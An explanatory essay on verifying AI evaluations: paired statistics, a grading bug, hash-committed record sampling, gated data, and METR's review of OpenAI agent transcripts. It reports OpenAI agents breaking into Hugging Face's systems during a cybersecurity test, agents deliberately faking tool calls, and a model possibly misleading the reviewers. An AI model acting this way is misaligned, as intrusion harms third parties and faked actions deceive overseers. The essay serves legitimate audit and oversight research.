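Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B on a confidential 300-item test and publishes only the anonymous score matrix. Model A scores 70% and model B 76%. An outsider who had only these averages and treated them as independent would get a *z* of 1.66, below the usual threshold of 1.96. With the matrix, the outsider can run a paired test, which gives a *z* of 2.36, so B seems to be better.

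But the harness can't parse numbers written with commas. It marked 15 of Model A's correct answers (5% of the test) wrong for this reason, while Model B got credit on the same items because it wrote plain digits.

| | As published | With the 15 answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 190 | 205 |
| Only B solves | 38 | 23 |
| Only A solves | 20 | 20 |
| Neither solves | 52 | 52 |
| Scores of A and B | 70% and 76% | 75% and 76% |
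| Paired *z* | 2.36 | 0.46 |

B's lead has almost disappeared. The outsider did the statistics correctly, but she can't tell that the scores are faulty, because in the matrix the 15 wrongly marked answers look exactly like A's real failures.

Now suppose the evaluator also publishes A's full records for 50 items chosen at random. If each has a 5% chance of containing the fault, the probability of seeing it at least once is

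1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The true figure is slightly higher, about 94%, because the evaluator draws 50 different items from only 300. A fault on a single item has only a one-in-six chance of appearing in the sample.

The sample is likely to reveal a common fault but is too small to estimate precisely how many records it affects. It will typically contain two or three of the 15 faulty records. If the outsider finds two, the total could plausibly be anything from 2 to 38, so she can't work out A's correct score. The evaluator can correct the score by fixing the rule, re-grading all 300 stored outputs in private and publishing a new matrix.

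She can also use the matrix to choose which records to request. B's lead comes from the 38 items that only B solved, and 15 of those contain the fault. If she gets A's records for ten of the 38, chosen at random, she has a 99.8% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and the evaluator discloses ten items instead of 50. The sample wouldn't show how common the fault is across the test. She should ask for B's records on the same ten items too, in case the harness unfairly favored B.

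### Gated data and embargoes

Access agreements like TREC's can cover a whole archive or only part of it. For GAUGE, their financial-modelling benchmark, Lu and colleagues plan to restrict access to the cleaned spreadsheets and make the run records public.

The public tier should be enough for some substantial checks. GAUGE caps the score of any financial model with a serious structural fault, such as a balance sheet that doesn't balance. Lu and colleagues report that removing these caps would reverse the order of 11 of the 276 pairs of AI agents. A reader should be able to test that claim from the run records alone, but would need the restricted tier to check that the figures given to the agents match an analyst's original work.

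An embargo delays access for everyone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* treats release after a fixed embargo, held-out items and verified access as compatible with its proposal. Cruz and Aji would release the tasks and code of their sealed exam after the results. For tasks that reveal security weaknesses, they suggest waiting longer or removing the exploit text.

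If the organisers found a scoring bug during the exam, they would disclose it, repair the harness and re-run every submission. Re-running everything treats all companies equally, but scores would change partly by chance as well as because of the repair, and companies running models on their own servers would already have received the tasks. If the bug affected only the grading, re-grading the stored outputs would avoid both problems. Nobody has yet piloted the exam, so its costs and whether companies would take part are unknown.

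The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post for the AAIMES Network suggests adjusting the level of detail to the reader. It also suggests that impartial third parties keep held-out items and run the tests on them. This protects the items well, but the public has to trust the third party's harness.

### METR's access to OpenAI's records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

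The researchers spent six days there over three visits. They had seven agreed questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers could interview staff and ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free model access for the analysis.

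OpenAI chose the material and first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from a message board that the agents had used and searched the transcripts for the source of each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. METR could trace only three of them, though OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

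OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search much like one METR had proposed. With some overlap, METR had about 1,300 in total. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to an agent in the set. It estimated that the transcripts now covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. METR could estimate how much was missing because it could compare the transcripts with a second set of records, the message board. A reviewer who gets only the chosen transcripts can't make that comparison.

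OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. Some redactions affect the methods, including part of the calculation of how much activity was missing. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise, but readers cannot check this.

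METR also reports serious limits on its analysis. The transcripts were too long to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the researchers missed for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled the researchers. METR also estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked, though all the cases it found were small tests.

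The review was shorter than those described in some proposals. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had earlier acknowledged that a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months, but said that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The most extensive level of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes full internal reports and transcripts and lasts more than 20 business days.

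Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend stronger terms for evaluators who work inside a company.

| | METR at OpenAI | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six days | Continuous, with a public report at least every quarter |
| Access to records | Data that OpenAI supplied | The same access as employees doing similar work |
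| Refusals | No general rule reported | The company gives a specific reason |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | A narrow right to remove sensitive information |
| Effect of redactions | METR says whether they matter | The evaluator says whether they matter |

METR's review responded to one incident, so continuous access would have made little sense. But a narrower right to redact would have been useful even in a six-day review.

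### Who chooses the sample, the readers and the reviewer

An evaluator who chooses which records to publish may choose flattering ones. The obvious answer is to let someone else choose, but the evaluator could still edit the chosen records before handing them over. Hashes can prevent this:

1. The evaluator adds a random secret string to each of the 300 records and publishes a numbered list of their hashes, along with the score matrix.
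2. A reviewer then picks 50 numbers at random.
3. The evaluator releases those 50 records with their secret strings.
4. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the scores against the matrix.

The secret strings stop outsiders from guessing the contents of the other 250 records. If the evaluator changes a chosen record, its hash no longer matches, and if the evaluator refuses to release one, everyone can see that it is missing. When a chosen record is too dangerous to publish, an independent body could open it instead.

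This procedure can't show that the records were genuine when the evaluator hashed them. An evaluator could also run the test five times and hash only the best run. Cruz and Aji cite a related practice on Chatbot Arena, where companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model before making one public. Their exam makes developers commit to one version. An evaluator could similarly announce each run in advance, including the model and the number of attempts, but outsiders would need the provider's logs to know that there were no other runs.

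An evaluator that vets applicants may turn away the people most likely to find a fault. Written criteria, applied by an outside body, help prevent this. Charnock and colleagues want companies to explain why they deny an evaluator information, and applicants who are refused restricted data could reasonably expect an explanation too. The access agreement also has to let researchers publish criticism without approval. Admitting several groups is better than relying on one, because they can check one another's work.

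A single reviewer may also depend on the developer for future access. METR's researchers worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after later incidents. METR says this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to leading AI systems is still at the developer's discretion, and that some companies don't usually name the third parties they work with. Without those names, the public can't tell whether a company has stopped working with a critical reviewer.

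Terms agreed in advance for a fixed period would make it harder for a developer to end access after one unfavorable report. Reviewers can also disclose their ties to the developer, as the Canadian institute recommends. These measures reduce reviewers' dependence on the developer but don't remove it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but these commitments are voluntary and they could withdraw them.

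Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. But the developer picks the auditor, and a compliance audit doesn't have to include reading evaluation records. Charnock and colleagues point to banking and nuclear power as precedents for on-site inspection. In the United States, government inspectors in both industries have a legal right of access.
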